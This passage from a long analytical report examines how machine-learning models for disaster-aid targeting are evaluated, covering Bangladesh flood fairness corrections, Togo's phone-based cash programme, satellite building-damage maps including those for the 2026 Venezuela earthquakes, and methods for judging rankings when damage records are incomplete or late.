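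Parity is the right correction only when districts suffered equal damage and the difference in their records comes from reporting. Suppose recorded damage averages $4 million in one district and $8 million in another. If both actually suffered $8 million and the first reported only half of it, removing the difference removes the reporting bias. If the first actually suffered $4 million, the same correction sends aid to the wrong place. The records are identical in both cases, so an agency cannot find out which case it is in by working on the model.

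### Problems with the Bangladesh figures

The paper reports average damage of $8.14 million per sub-district, which comes to about $708 million across 87 sub-districts, but its stated total is $405.5 million, or an average of $4.66 million. Yesmin and Akter also describe their damage and poverty sources as district-level, but do not explain how they turned figures for 11 districts into figures for 87 sub-districts. If they used a formula to split the district totals, the model may have learned the formula rather than the effects of the flood.

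The reported results are also inconsistent. In one table, the difference in error between the wetlands and elsewhere is $0.67 million after debiasing, but the text gives the same error for both. According to the text, five sub-districts also move into the top 20%, but the top 20% of the 17 test areas is only three areas.

Even without these inconsistencies, 17 test areas in 11 districts would be weak evidence. Most districts can have only one or two, so the 30% fall in error for Sunamganj may depend on a couple of areas, and the paper gives no margin of error. The test areas also come from the same flood and the same districts as the training areas. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) found that models scored higher on random splits like this one than on whole administrative divisions left out of training.

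An agency couldn't use the model in the first days after a flood, because the model needs counts of damaged roads, wells and clinics. Its labels come from the post-disaster needs assessment, which Yesmin and Akter acknowledge may undercount remote areas. An undercount would distort both the damage predictions and the measured errors, so the measured errors could be equal even if the model underestimated damage in every remote village.

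Yesmin (2026), in *FairHealth*, nevertheless packaged the method as free software that produces a ranking with one command. The accompanying paper repeats the original results without a new test. It also lists $159.6 million of damage for the area that rose from 14th to 6th, but that is the figure for the whole Sunamganj district. The original paper gives $14.2 million for that area.

### Togo's check against surveys

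In contrast, the designers of Novissi, the cash programme in Togo, surveyed people to find out how poor they were. The government launched Novissi in April 2020, when pandemic lockdowns stopped many people from working. It had no register of poor households, and first paid informal workers around the capital. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022) how they helped extend the programme to the countryside.

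Togo's aid programme ranked places, then the people within them. A model based on satellite images had already estimated the relative wealth of every square of land 2.4 kilometres wide. The population-weighted average of these estimates gave a score for each of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, and the programme went to the poorest 100. A second model then used records of calls, texts, data use and mobile payments to estimate how poor each mobile subscriber in those cantons was. It was trained on a phone survey of 8,915 people. The budget covered the poorest 29% of those who registered.

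Aiken and colleagues tested the second model on survey respondents they had left out of its training. Its exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29% that it missed, was 53%. Choosing at random would have missed about 70%, and the other methods the government could have used missed between 59% and 78%.

Paying everyone in the poorest of the 100 cantons would have missed 67%, hardly better than chance. In a simulated nationwide programme, the same method missed 52%, close to the phone model's 50%. Ranking places works much better when they differ a lot than when they are all poor. The rural comparison may somewhat understate how well choosing by canton works, because many respondents weren't sure which canton they lived in.

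The survey wasn't a perfect measure of need either. A phone interview was too short to measure what people consumed, so Aiken and colleagues used a score based on belongings and household details. That score captures about 48% of the variation in consumption. The choice of measure can change which places rank highest. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, only 17 of the 25 divisions chosen using a measure of consumption poverty were also chosen using an index of belongings.

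Even an imperfect survey allowed a better fairness test than the one in Bangladesh. For each group, Aiken and colleagues compared the share the model selected with the share who were truly among the poorest. If 40% of one ethnic group and 20% of another are that poor, the model should select 40% of the first and 20% of the second, rather than the same share of both. No method matched the true shares exactly, and methods based on geography had the largest gaps. The phone model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. The test can't detect when a model selects the right share of a group but the wrong people in it.

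All these figures leave out people without phones, who could not receive the money. In a national survey from 2018–19, 77% of rural households had a phone. If poor households were just as likely to have one, the model could find about 36% of all the rural poor, down from 47%. The true figure is probably lower, since households that gave no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for the others. Individual ownership was more unequal, with 33% of rural women and 71% of rural men having a phone. Many people with phones also missed out, because only about 40% of those eligible tried to register and 72% of attempts succeeded.

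### How quickly such models go out of date

Novissi's designers finished the phone survey just before the rural payments began, so their data was fresh. When they repeated the test with a model or phone records about 18 months old, precision fell by 10% to 14%, which removed most of the advantage over ranking by geography.

*Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) followed 505 phone users in Haiti. A model trained on data from 2018 explained 19% of the variation in wealth that year, but only 13% about two years later. According to the abstract, a newly trained model did better than the old one, but in the results table it explained only 10%. Phone records may have become less informative as people moved to apps such as WhatsApp and changed their habits during the pandemic, in which case retraining won't help much. With so few people, the difference between 13% and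 10% could also be due to chance.

Phone records mostly reflect lasting wealth, which is a bigger worry for disaster relief. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions from phone records with surveys in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlations were 0.20 to 0.59 for household belongings, but only 0.04 to 0.17 for food security. The study had one survey per country, so it could not test whether the method detects a family's sudden fall into need.

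Models based on household surveys have missed such falls. The World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis* describes tests in which researchers trained four kinds of model on one survey and used them to predict poverty in the next. In Afghanistan, poverty rose from 38% to 54.5% between 2011–12 and 2016–17. Models that relied on housing, education and belongings, which barely change when a family loses its income, predicted between 34% and 43%. Adding answers that change quickly, such as whether the family had eaten meat in the past week, raised the simplest model's prediction to 53.3%, and more complex algorithms did no better.

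These tests concern national poverty rates, not rankings. An outdated model could still rank districts correctly if a crisis impoverished them all equally. But floods and cyclones harm some districts more than others, so a model that relies on slow-changing data will favour places that were poor before the storm over places the storm has just ruined.

### Reweighting past storms

A model can also fail because the next storm is unlike the ones it was trained on. *Improved Transferability of Data-Driven Damage Models Through Sample Selection Bias Correction* (Wagenaar, Hermawan and colleagues, 2021) addressed this problem using about 1,600 municipal records from 12 Philippine typhoons. The share of houses destroyed by Typhoon Haiyan in 2013 was nearly six times the average for all 12, so a model trained on the other 11 had few comparable cases.

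Sample-selection correction gives more weight to the training records that most resemble the new event. In one version, a record's weight is the share of similar places in the new event divided by their share in the training data. If municipalities with very strong winds make up 5% of the training records but 30% of the municipalities in a new typhoon's path, each of their training records counts six times. Wagenaar and colleagues tried choosing the weights by matching the averages of all the variables, by matching clusters of similar municipalities, and by matching wind speed alone. They also generated artificial records resembling the heavily weighted ones, so that the model would not depend on a few extreme cases.

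Without the correction, a neural network predicted that Haiyan would destroy less than 30% of houses in every municipality. The correction raised its highest predictions to 60%, in line with the actual damage. Across the 12 typhoons, wind-based weights and artificial records reduced the average error of a random forest, another type of model, from 5.5 to 4.4 percentage points. Relative errors improved less, so the benefit was mostly in the hardest-hit places.

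This is good evidence that reweighting improves damage estimates, but Wagenaar and colleagues did not test whether it improves a ranking. Raising every prediction for an extreme storm leaves the order unchanged, though it could help the storm meet a fixed trigger for aid, such as the Philippine Red Cross's.

An agency can calculate the weights before landfall, because they depend only on inputs such as forecast wind and roof materials. For the same reason, they can't correct for missing damage reports. The method assumes that the recorded damage is correct and that similar places suffer similar damage in similar winds. If remote municipalities recorded only a third of their losses, and the next typhoon is heading for them, the correction gives those incomplete records more influence.

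### Which corrections need outside data

*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) tries to correct the records themselves. It estimates how much reporting bias affects the property losses recorded in a database of US counties, and finds the most bias for floods and less for hurricanes and wildfires. This approach is more direct than hiding the district, but it needs other measurements that track the real losses and don't have the same gaps as the reports.

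Most of the other corrections also depend on information from outside the damage records.

| Correction | Does it need outside data on true need? |
|---|---|
| Equal average predictions in every district | Yes, to establish whether the districts really suffered equally |
| Equal errors in every district | Yes, because errors against incomplete records can be equal when the real ones are not |
| Selecting each group in line with its true poverty rate | Yes, from a survey that includes people the model cannot see |
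| Retraining on newer data | Yes, if conditions have changed since the last survey |
| Sample-selection weights | No, if past damage records are complete and only the mix of places or storms has changed; otherwise yes |

These data don't have to cover every community. If the records show $4 million of damage in one district and $8 million in another, surveyors could visit a random sample of villages in each. Finding similar losses would justify removing the difference, and finding half as much damage in the first district would justify keeping it.

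## How satellite damage maps are checked on the ground

A satellite photographs a village whether or not its officials file a report, so satellite images seem like a faster source of outside data than a survey of villages. The images show only roofs and rubble from above, and only where clouds don't block the view. Someone still has to compare the damage map made from them with real buildings, and researchers have done this for only a few disasters.

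### From two photographs to a district score

Most damage maps start from two images of the same place, taken before and after the disaster. An analyst or a model compares the two images at each building's outline and gives the building a damage class. The usual classes are no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed. The outlines usually come from an open source such as OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers maintain.

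People still do much of the work of mapping damage from satellite images. Experts at the EU's Copernicus service mostly read the images by eye, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026). The UN Satellite Centre began using DISHA's damage tool in late 2025 and has since deployed it 11 times in nine countries.

Microsoft's free platform HASTE needs only the image from after the disaster. As Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) explain in *HASTE*, an analyst marks some intact and damaged buildings on the new image, and the platform trains a small model on that image alone. The model classifies every pixel, and each building gets the score

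damaged pixels inside the outline ÷ usable pixels inside the outline.

A building with 200 usable pixels, 90 of them damaged, scores 45%. Someone has to decide what score counts as damaged. Microsoft's map of Mandalay after the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025 showed 515 buildings as 80% to 100% damaged and another 1,524 as between 20% and 80% damaged, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 20% nearly quadruples the count, from 515 to 2,039.

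The number or share of damaged buildings in a district gives its score. Errors on single buildings don't cancel out in this total unless misses and false alarms happen to balance. On average,

buildings flagged = buildings truly damaged × recall ÷ precision.

After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, Robinson and colleagues estimated 86% recall and 71% precision for their damage map of Montego Bay, and 76% recall and 91% precision for St. Elizabeth parish. If each place had 1,000 damaged buildings, the maps would flag about 1,210 buildings in Montego Bay and 835 in St. Elizabeth. A ranking by raw counts would put Montego Bay ahead of St. Elizabeth, with a count 45% higher, even though both had the same damage.

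HASTE's reports correct for this by estimating the total from a sample of buildings an analyst has checked. That is good practice, but the analyst usually checks them on the same image, so the correction also misses damage that doesn't show from above.

### What the labels record

Most damage models learn from xBD, a public dataset of about 850,000 building outlines from 19 disasters. People assigned its damage labels by looking at satellite images, and they may have misjudged some buildings. A model can therefore match the labels well and still be wrong about the actual damage.

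Overhead images can miss cracked walls, broken columns and collapsed floors when the roof is still in place. For floods, xBD defines damage largely by the water around a building, so a house standing in water counts as damaged even though it may look untouched once the water drains.

The labels also contain ordinary mistakes. Cioppa and colleagues list overlapping class definitions, debris next to an intact building, and outlines that don't line up with the image. They add that "possibly damaged", a class that Copernicus uses, reflects the analyst's doubt rather than the building's physical state.

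Researchers often test new methods against labels of this kind. *Integrating post-event very high resolution SAR imagery and machine learning*, for example, tested a radar method against a map of Kahramanmaraş, Türkiye, that Copernicus had made from optical satellite images. But *Earthquake damage mapped more comprehensively and accurately by radar satellites* found that radar maps outperformed optical ones after the same 2023 earthquakes. If that is right, a test against optical labels may count some of radar's correct detections as false alarms.

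### Judging a building by its neighbours

Damage usually comes in clusters, so a model can score well by labelling a building according to the damage around it. Guo, Wan and colleagues tested nine leading models for this shortcut in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026). All nine gave at least 94% of buildings the right damage level when most of the neighbours had the same level. But they missed 32% to 50% of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones, and labelled 22% to 43% of intact buildings as damaged when most of the neighbours were damaged.

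Isolated damage might be harder to see, so Guo and colleagues cut buildings out of their images and pasted them, unchanged, into other neighbourhoods. They left out floods, where the surroundings are part of the label. Models classified only 11% to 23% of damaged buildings as damaged after they were moved into intact neighbourhoods, but 73% to 87% of intact buildings as damaged after they were moved into badly damaged ones. This is strong evidence that the surroundings drive the models' classifications, though the pasted scenes are artificial and failure rates on real scenes are lower.

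The shortcut biases a ranking against districts where the damage is scattered. If a district had 1,000 damaged houses scattered among intact ones, the map would show only 500 to 680 of them. If a tornado flattened whole blocks, the map would show most of the damaged houses and mark some intact ones as damaged. Excluding floods, isolated buildings make up only 10% of the damaged buildings in the xBD test set, so this error barely lowers a model's score on the benchmark. In İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the 2023 earthquakes, they made up 43%.

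Guo and colleagues combined each model with two others, one that is given only the building and one trained on buildings with their surroundings swapped. This removed 8% to 18% of the errors on buildings that differ from their neighbours.

### Scores on disasters the model has not seen

Agencies need maps of new disasters, but many published scores come from testing models on disasters that also appear in their training data. In a 2020 study of 13 disasters, Valentijn and colleagues at 510, the team behind the Philippine typhoon model, found that a model trained on past disasters was less accurate on a new one.

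Newer models have the same weakness. In *Keep Your Friends Close, and the Right Neighbours Closer*, Hasan and Yeum (2026) scored their model on the standard xBD test, then on each disaster after training it without any data from that disaster. They used macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the four damage classes.

*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on the BRIGHT Challenge, a public competition that made the same comparison using an optical image from before the disaster and a radar image from after it. Teams first competed on new images of disasters that were in the training data. The final round used two 2025 disasters that were not, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. The competition's score, mean average precision, also runs from 0 to 1 but is much stricter, because a team has to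 find and outline each building as well as classify it. The two kinds of score are not comparable.

| Model | Measure | Familiar disasters | Unseen disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and Yeum, full model | Macro-F1 | 0.873 | 0.503 |
| Hasan and Yeum, without neighbours | Macro-F1 | 0.822 | 0.433 |
| BRIGHT, winner of the final round | Mean average precision | not reported | 0.182 |
| BRIGHT, leader on familiar disasters | Mean average precision | 0.513 | 0.069 |
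| BRIGHT, public baseline | Mean average precision | 0.184 | 0.021 |

The team that led on familiar disasters lost 87% of its score on the new ones. The rank correlation between teams' scores in the two rounds was 0.35, so an agency that chose a model by its score on past disasters could easily choose a poor one. Two new disasters are too few to show which model is best in general, but every team that competed in both rounds did worse on the new disasters.

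The models' errors are mostly in judging damage, not in finding buildings. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) applied models trained on the xBD dataset to the Türkiye earthquakes. The baseline model located buildings with an F1 score of 0.84 but scored 0.18 for destroyed buildings, 0.03 for major damage and zero for minor damage.

HASTE avoids much of this problem by training on the new disaster itself. In tests on xBD, Robinson and colleagues labeled 1% of the training buildings in each disaster, a few dozen, and fitted a simple classifier to features from a general image model. With the best features, the classifier ranked a damaged building above an intact one about 84% of the time. With 10% of the buildings labeled, it reached 91%, compared with 88% for a conventional network trained on all the labels. This approach deals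 convincingly with unfamiliar roofs and lighting, but it can't correct for damage that the analyst misses when labeling the examples.

### Comparing maps with real buildings

The older field checks used coarser images and human readers, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models perform, but they found problems that persist. After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, hundreds of volunteers marked damaged buildings on aerial and satellite images. Booth and colleagues later compared such readings with surveys on foot and found that overhead images showed total collapse much better than severe damage to buildings that were still standing.

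After Typhoon Haiyan in 2013, the American Red Cross and REACH, a group that runs humanitarian surveys, sent teams to buildings that online volunteers had assessed from satellite images. The volunteers' maps of roads and buildings were useful, but their damage classes were too unreliable to direct aid.

Nepal offered a far larger test. After the 2015 earthquake, government surveyors went from house to house in the worst-hit districts to decide who qualified for rebuilding grants, and recorded more than 700,000 buildings. Such a count takes many months. Loos, Lallemant and colleagues used field data from Nepal in *G-DIF* (2020) to ask how much an agency could learn from a few visits. Their method, regression kriging, estimates damage at an unvisited place as

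prediction from remote data + correction from nearby field visits.

The prediction comes from a regression fitted at the visited places, with inputs such as shaking strength and radar changes. The correction is a weighted average of the regression's errors at those places, with more weight on the closer ones. For example, if the regression predicts that 30% of the houses in a village are damaged, but surveyors found more damage than predicted in nearby villages, the correction might add six percentage points and bring the estimate to 36%. The method also gives a margin of error, which is wider far from the visited places.

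Loos and colleagues found that even a few surveys could make the estimates more accurate than a standard engineering forecast. The regression gives little weight to remote data that don't match the field visits, so an agency doesn't need to know in advance which satellite product to trust. But if surveyors visit only villages near the road, the corrections may not suit villages farther away.

Recent field checks have given very different results. After a tornado hit the small town of Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023, a forerunner of HASTE reached 86% precision and 80% recall against field data. Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, tested Microsoft's map of the Türkiye earthquakes on clinics and hospitals. According to Robinson and colleagues, the map left 94% of the undamaged facilities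 unflagged but found only 43% of the damaged ones.

Part of the gap is probably due to the type of disaster, since a tornado tears off roofs, while an earthquake can ruin a building without moving its roof. HASTE's method also ignores rubble that falls outside a building's outline. Ramachandran and colleagues raised the share of damaged health facilities found to 71% by combining predictions over a wider area, but this also produced more false alarms. The result is encouraging for ranking neighbourhoods, though health facilities may not be typical of housing.

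Agreement beyond chance between Microsoft's map and a similar one from Google was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An agency could therefore have received quite different lists of damaged clinics depending on which company it asked.

### Venezuela in 2026

Two earthquakes, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, struck the coast of Venezuela within a minute of each other on 24 June 2026. Microsoft used HASTE to map about 210 square kilometres of the coast around La Guaira. Cloud hid 3,000 of the roughly 72,000 buildings, and the model flagged 8,400 of the rest (12%) as damaged.

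Catholic Relief Services and its partner Caritas Venezuela used this map to find badly hit areas and prioritise assistance, and OCHA passed it on to other organisations. These accounts come from Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026), which summarises a report that Microsoft published on 22 September. They do not test the map's accuracy.

No one appears to have published a field check of the Venezuelan maps by early December 2026. Robinson and colleagues give precision and recall for Jamaica and Madagascar but not for Venezuela.

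The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), which organises volunteer mapping, made its own maps with a model trained on xBD. The shares below are calculated from the counts for six areas on its dataset page, *2026 Venezuela earthquake*.

| Area | Buildings | Flagged as damaged | Share flagged | Share destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas | 157,252 | 13,827 | 8.8% | 0.16% |
| Catia La Mar | 24,495 | 3,063 | 12.5% | 1.16% |
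| La Guaira | 18,430 | 3,244 | 17.6% | 0.76% |
| Morón | 12,369 | 982 | 7.9% | 0.61% |
| Caraballeda | 5,366 | 434 | 8.1% | 1.10% |
| Naiguatá | 2,438 | 519 | 21.3% | 0.66% |

Caracas comes first by number of flagged buildings, Naiguatá by share flagged and Catia La Mar by share destroyed. Caraballeda is last by number and fifth by share flagged, but second by share destroyed. A small change in the count can also alter the ranking by share destroyed. The model classed only 59 buildings in Caraballeda as destroyed, and ten more would move the town to first place.

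Even if every entry on a damage map were correct, ranking communities by the number of damaged buildings could put them in the wrong order for relief. A collapsed block of 60 flats and a collapsed one-room house each count as one building. Families may also need shelter because they can't return to an intact building until an engineer declares it safe, and the count leaves them out.

The figures for Caracas need particular care because, according to HOT, damage there is mostly inside buildings or in weak ground floors, where overhead images can't show it. HOT's model still flagged 13,827 buildings, 87% of them for minor damage, while a separate radar analysis detected no damage in the city. The model may have flagged thousands of intact buildings and missed many of the dangerous ones. HOT offers the layer only as a screening aid.

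HOT merged its predictions with Microsoft's and asked volunteers to check them in MapSwipe, an app for reviewing images. This account comes from a post by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, written partly by a HOT manager. AWS reports that the volunteers finished three cities, but HOT's dataset page, with figures from early July, marks only La Guaira as validated. The volunteers can remove obvious mistakes, such as a shadow that the model labeled as rubble, but they are looking at the same roofs from above that the model analyzed.

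The closest thing to a field check is a revised estimate of debris. Five days after the earthquakes, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) used satellite images, AI and engineering assumptions to estimate 1.2 million tonnes of rubble. UNDP's *The power of data* (2026) reports that better images and field validation raised the figure to 2.1 million tonnes by mid-July. The early estimate was far too low, but the published totals don't show whether it was equally low in every neighbourhood. If it was, the error would not have changed a ranking of neighbourhoods by debris.

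Estimates for the whole country vary even more. Two days after the earthquakes, UNDP put direct physical damage at $6.7 billion. PreventionWeb's *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE)* later put damage to buildings and infrastructure at $19.6 billion. The Free Press Journal's *Satellite assessment indicates widespread damage* reports that a radar analysis released by NASA estimated 58,870 damaged or destroyed buildings across the region. The analysis covers a much larger area than Microsoft's map, so the two counts can't be used to check each other.

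### Buildings and places missing from the map

A building hidden by cloud has no damage score, and how an agency treats such buildings can change a ranking. In Jamaica, cloud hid 65,000 of 110,000 buildings in the Black River images and 17,000 of 61,000 in Montego Bay. If the hurricane had damaged half the buildings in each place, a perfect count of the visible damage would be 22,500 buildings in Black River and 22,000 in Montego Bay. The two places would look about equally hard hit, but the true totals would be 55,000 and 30,500.

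Ranking districts by the share of visible buildings that are damaged solves this if the hidden areas resemble the visible ones, which they may not if cloud settled over the hills. An agency can instead calculate the minimum and maximum number of damaged buildings in each district. In the same example, Black River has at least 22,500 damaged buildings and at most 87,500, if every hidden building is damaged. If two districts' ranges overlap, the agency can't be certain which ranks higher until someone obtains another image or goes there.

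Radar works through cloud and at night, though distortions and noise can blur the edges of buildings.

Missing building outlines are harder to notice than cloud because they leave no gap on the map. HASTE scores only buildings whose outlines it already has. OpenStreetMap is incomplete in places with few volunteers, and even a good map is out of date where a settlement is growing fast. If a hillside has 1,000 shacks and the map shows only 300, the other 700 are missing from both the number damaged and the total, so the percentage damaged can look normal.

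A size limit can have a similar effect. Robinson and colleagues' estimates for Black River, Montego Bay and the Madagascan city of Toamasina cover only buildings larger than 50 square metres. They would leave out a shack six metres by six, even though people who live in such shacks may have the least money to rebuild.

The first round of satellite images leaves out some places. HOT's first Venezuelan release, on 28 June, covered Caracas and four nearby coastal towns. HOT added Morón, about 120 kilometres further west, on 2 July, after a satellite photographed it on 29 June. The model then flagged 982 buildings there. An agency that treated the first release as a complete list would have recorded no damage in Morón.

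The format of a map can hide the same error. Copernicus analysts typically mark damaged buildings with points and leave the others blank. Cioppa and colleagues warn that a blank spot may be an intact building, open ground or a place that nobody examined. A usable map needs a separate layer that shows which buildings analysts could assess.

### When inspectors visit only flagged areas

In early July, UNDP and the Venezuelan government sent drones over the priority areas that UNDP's satellite-based assessment had identified. This was sensible because drones were scarce and detailed images help most where many buildings need repair or demolition. But flights over those areas can't show how much damage the assessment missed elsewhere.

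Suppose a town has 10,000 buildings and an earthquake has damaged 1,000 of them. A map flags 800, of which 500 are truly damaged. Inspectors who visit all 800 will find the 300 false alarms and measure the map's precision correctly, at 62.5%. But they will record only the 500 damaged buildings that the map flagged, so the map's measured recall will be 100%. Its true recall is 50%, because the other 500 damaged buildings are among the 9,200 that nobody visited.

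Inspecting more flagged buildings won't reveal the damaged ones the model missed, however careful the inspectors are. Retraining the model on their results can make it worse. The model gets 300 new examples of intact buildings that look damaged and none of damaged buildings that look intact, so it learns to flag fewer buildings.

Inspectors could expose the problem by also visiting a modest random sample of the unflagged buildings. In a sample of 400, they would expect to find about 22 damaged ones, or 5.5%. At that rate, the map would have missed roughly 500 damaged buildings among all 9,200 unflagged ones, with a 95% range of about 300 to 710. Its recall would then be between 41% and 62%, which is imprecise but enough to reject the figure of 100%.

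Sampling whole streets would be cheaper than visiting scattered buildings, but because damage tends to cluster, inspectors would need to check more buildings for the same precision. They also have to include areas with no building outlines, or they will miss the same informal houses that are missing from the map.

Venezuela may already have some of the data for such a check. A presidential commission there assesses whether buildings are fit to live in. It supplied a surveillance video for *Rigid Bodies as Accidental Seismoscopes* (2026), a study of how strongly the ground shook. If its engineers also inspected buildings outside the flagged areas, analysts could compare their findings with the satellite maps. Inspections that residents requested would not be a random sample, since people mostly call an engineer when they see cracks, but they could still reveal damaged buildings the maps missed.

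## How to judge a ranking before the final data arrive

Engineers' inspections, household surveys and official counts arrive over months or years, and an agency that waits for all of them will use an untested model through several storms. It can test the model sooner if it allows for gaps in the early data. Damage counts may still be growing, some places never report, some outcomes take years to occur, and surveys reach few households. Statisticians have a method for each of these problems, but each method relies on an assumption that can fail after a disaster. The University of Twente's *Validating Impact-Based Forecasts for Anticipatory Action* describes systematic validation of the forecasts behind early aid as relatively under-explored, and much of the evidence therefore comes from other fields.

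### Counts that are still growing

Damage counts usually rise for weeks, so a comparison between two storms or two provinces depends on the age of each record. Typhoon Kalmaegi made landfall in the Philippines on 4 November 2025 and Typhoon Fung-wong on 9 November. The table shows how many destroyed houses officials had recorded for each storm. The first Fung-wong figure comes from Manila Bulletin's *Super typhoon Uwan leaves 2 dead, trail of destruction across Luzon, Visayas* (2025) and the others from ReliefWeb.

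| Date of record | Kalmaegi: days since landfall | Kalmaegi: houses destroyed | Fung-wong: days since landfall | Fung-wong: houses destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 November | 7 | 20,500 | 1 | 89 |
| 20 November | 16 | 42,780 | 11 | 25,764 |

Kalmaegi looks 230 times as destructive as Fung-wong in the earlier records, but only 1.7 times as destructive in the later ones. Even the later comparison is unfair, because Kalmaegi's record was made five days longer after landfall than Fung-wong's. If Kalmaegi's count rose steadily between its two records, it was about 30,400 eleven days after landfall, only 18% above Fung-wong's count at the same point.

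The first count of houses damaged by Fung-wong was also misleading about where the damage was. Most of the 1,085 houses were in Regions 6, 9 and 13, in the central and southern Philippines, but the storm had come ashore in Aurora, on the northern island of Luzon. The Daily Tribune (2025) reported the same count and said that four coastal towns in Aurora were cut off. An evaluator using that count would have marked down a model for ranking Aurora first.

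The remedy is to save every version of the records with its publication date, decide beforehand how old the records should be when the model is scored (say 30 and 180 days after landfall), and compare only records of equal age. Economists already have such an archive in ALFRED, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which keeps every value published for a statistic and the date it became public, as *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) explains. Revisions to US consumer prices were negligible, but one revision changed a figure for annual GDP growth by 15.1 percentage points. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) sets up its forecasting task without assuming that any value is final.

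That precaution makes sense for disaster records too, because officials also correct them downward. According to *P540 billion damage to crops by 'Ulysses'?* (2020), the Philippine disaster council admitted that it had mistakenly reported 540 billion pesos of crop damage from a typhoon. Its total for agricultural damage at the time was 4.7 billion pesos.

The Philippine social welfare department (DSWD) numbers and dates its damage reports, which provide some of the material for a dated archive. For three typhoons in late 2024, DSWD (2024) counted 69,517 damaged houses on 5 December and 70,254 three reports later, a rise of 1% in six days. A count that levels off like this is a better basis for a test than one that doubles every week. But a count can also level off because reports stop arriving before officials have counted every house.

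Researchers who combine old reports can easily lose track of their age. *Supplementary Material for Tropical Cyclone Impact Data in the Philippines* (Galloway, Catto and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources used for 85 cyclones. They include a final report for Typhoon Haiyan, the 47th situation report for Tropical Storm Washi and only the fifth for Severe Tropical Storm Nida. A model trained on such a mixture could learn to rate some storms as mild because officials had counted less of the damage.

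Comparing records of equal age still favours the provinces that count fastest. An analyst can adjust for this by dividing each early count by the share of the final count that the province usually reaches by that age. The adjustment is risky in the first days. For Kalmaegi, the analyst would have had to multiply the day 3 count, and any error in it, by about 90 to reach the late November count.

### Places that never report

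Some villages never send a report, however long the evaluator waits. If the evaluator knows how likely each village was to report, they can correct for the missing reports by weighting each village that did report by 1 divided by its chance of reporting. Each of these villages then also represents similar villages that didn't report.

Suppose 80 of 100 villages near a road report, and 20 of 100 in the mountains do. Among the villages that report, 40 near the road were badly hit, and the model flagged 36 of them. In the mountains, 10 were badly hit, and the model flagged 4. Recall on the raw reports is 40 out of 50, or 80%. With weights, each reporting roadside village counts as 1.25 villages and each reporting mountain village as 5. The model then found an estimated 65 of 100 badly hit villages, a weighted recall of 65%.

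This weighting assumes that badly hit mountain villages were as likely to report as other mountain villages. If the storm kept the worst-hit ones from reporting, the weighted figure is still wrong, though probably less so than the raw one. Every village must also have had some chance of reporting, because weighting can't account for a kind of village that never reports.

The result is also sensitive to the estimated chances. Community D in the earlier example recorded 2,100 people in need with a completeness of 30%, which gives the correct total of 7,000. An analyst who estimated its completeness at 45% would get about 4,700 and rank it below Community B, which has 6,000.

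When nobody knows how likely a village is to report, the evaluator can instead calculate the best and worst possible recall. Suppose 70 of 100 villages report, 28 of them were badly hit, and the model flagged 21 of the 28, for a measured recall of 75%. The model also flagged 10 of the 30 silent villages. In the best case, the storm badly hit those 10 and spared the other 20, so recall is 31 out of 38, or 82%. In the worst case, it spared those 10 and badly hit the other 20, so recall is 21 out of 48, or 44%.

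These bounds require no assumption about why villages were silent, but they are often too wide to support a conclusion. They can still show which villages are most useful to visit. If surveyors visited the 20 silent villages that the model had not flagged and found 5 badly hit, recall would be between 64% and 72%.

A third option is to use the model's own probabilities in place of missing labels until the labels arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) does this for models that make a continuous series of predictions. If a model gives each of 20 silent villages a 10% chance of being badly hit, they count as two badly hit villages. The bias in the resulting estimate depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are. If they are well calibrated, about one in ten of the villages given a 10% chance will be badly hit. On four real data sets,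 the method recovered the true recall in some settings but only partly corrected precision.

A method that treats a model's low probabilities as evidence that places were fine is a poor choice for a disaster model trained on incomplete records, because such a model gives low probabilities to places that rarely report.

A missing response can also mean different things in different fields. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) points out that a delay carries information, since a website user who has not responded to an offer by day 7 is less likely to ever respond. After a storm, a village that has sent no report by day 7 may have no damage, or it may have no phone signal and a flooded town hall. An evaluator should not let software treat every late report as probably meaning no damage.

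### Outcomes that take years

Some outcomes, such as a child's growth or a family's recovery from debt, take years to unfold. In the meantime, researchers can use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the later one. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measurements into one prediction of the later outcome.

Their method needs two data sets. The first is older and contains both the early and the late outcomes, so analysts can use it to learn how one predicts the other. The second shows who received the current programme and what their early outcomes were. In the simplest version,

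estimated long-term effect = sum over the early outcomes of (weight in predicting the late outcome × effect of the aid).

For example, suppose a cash payment raises the share of families eating three meals a day by 20 percentage points and the share keeping their livestock by 10. In an older survey, each extra point on the first measure goes with 0.1 points less child malnutrition a year later, and each extra point on the second with 0.2 points less. The estimated long-term effect is a 4-point drop in child malnutrition (20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.2).

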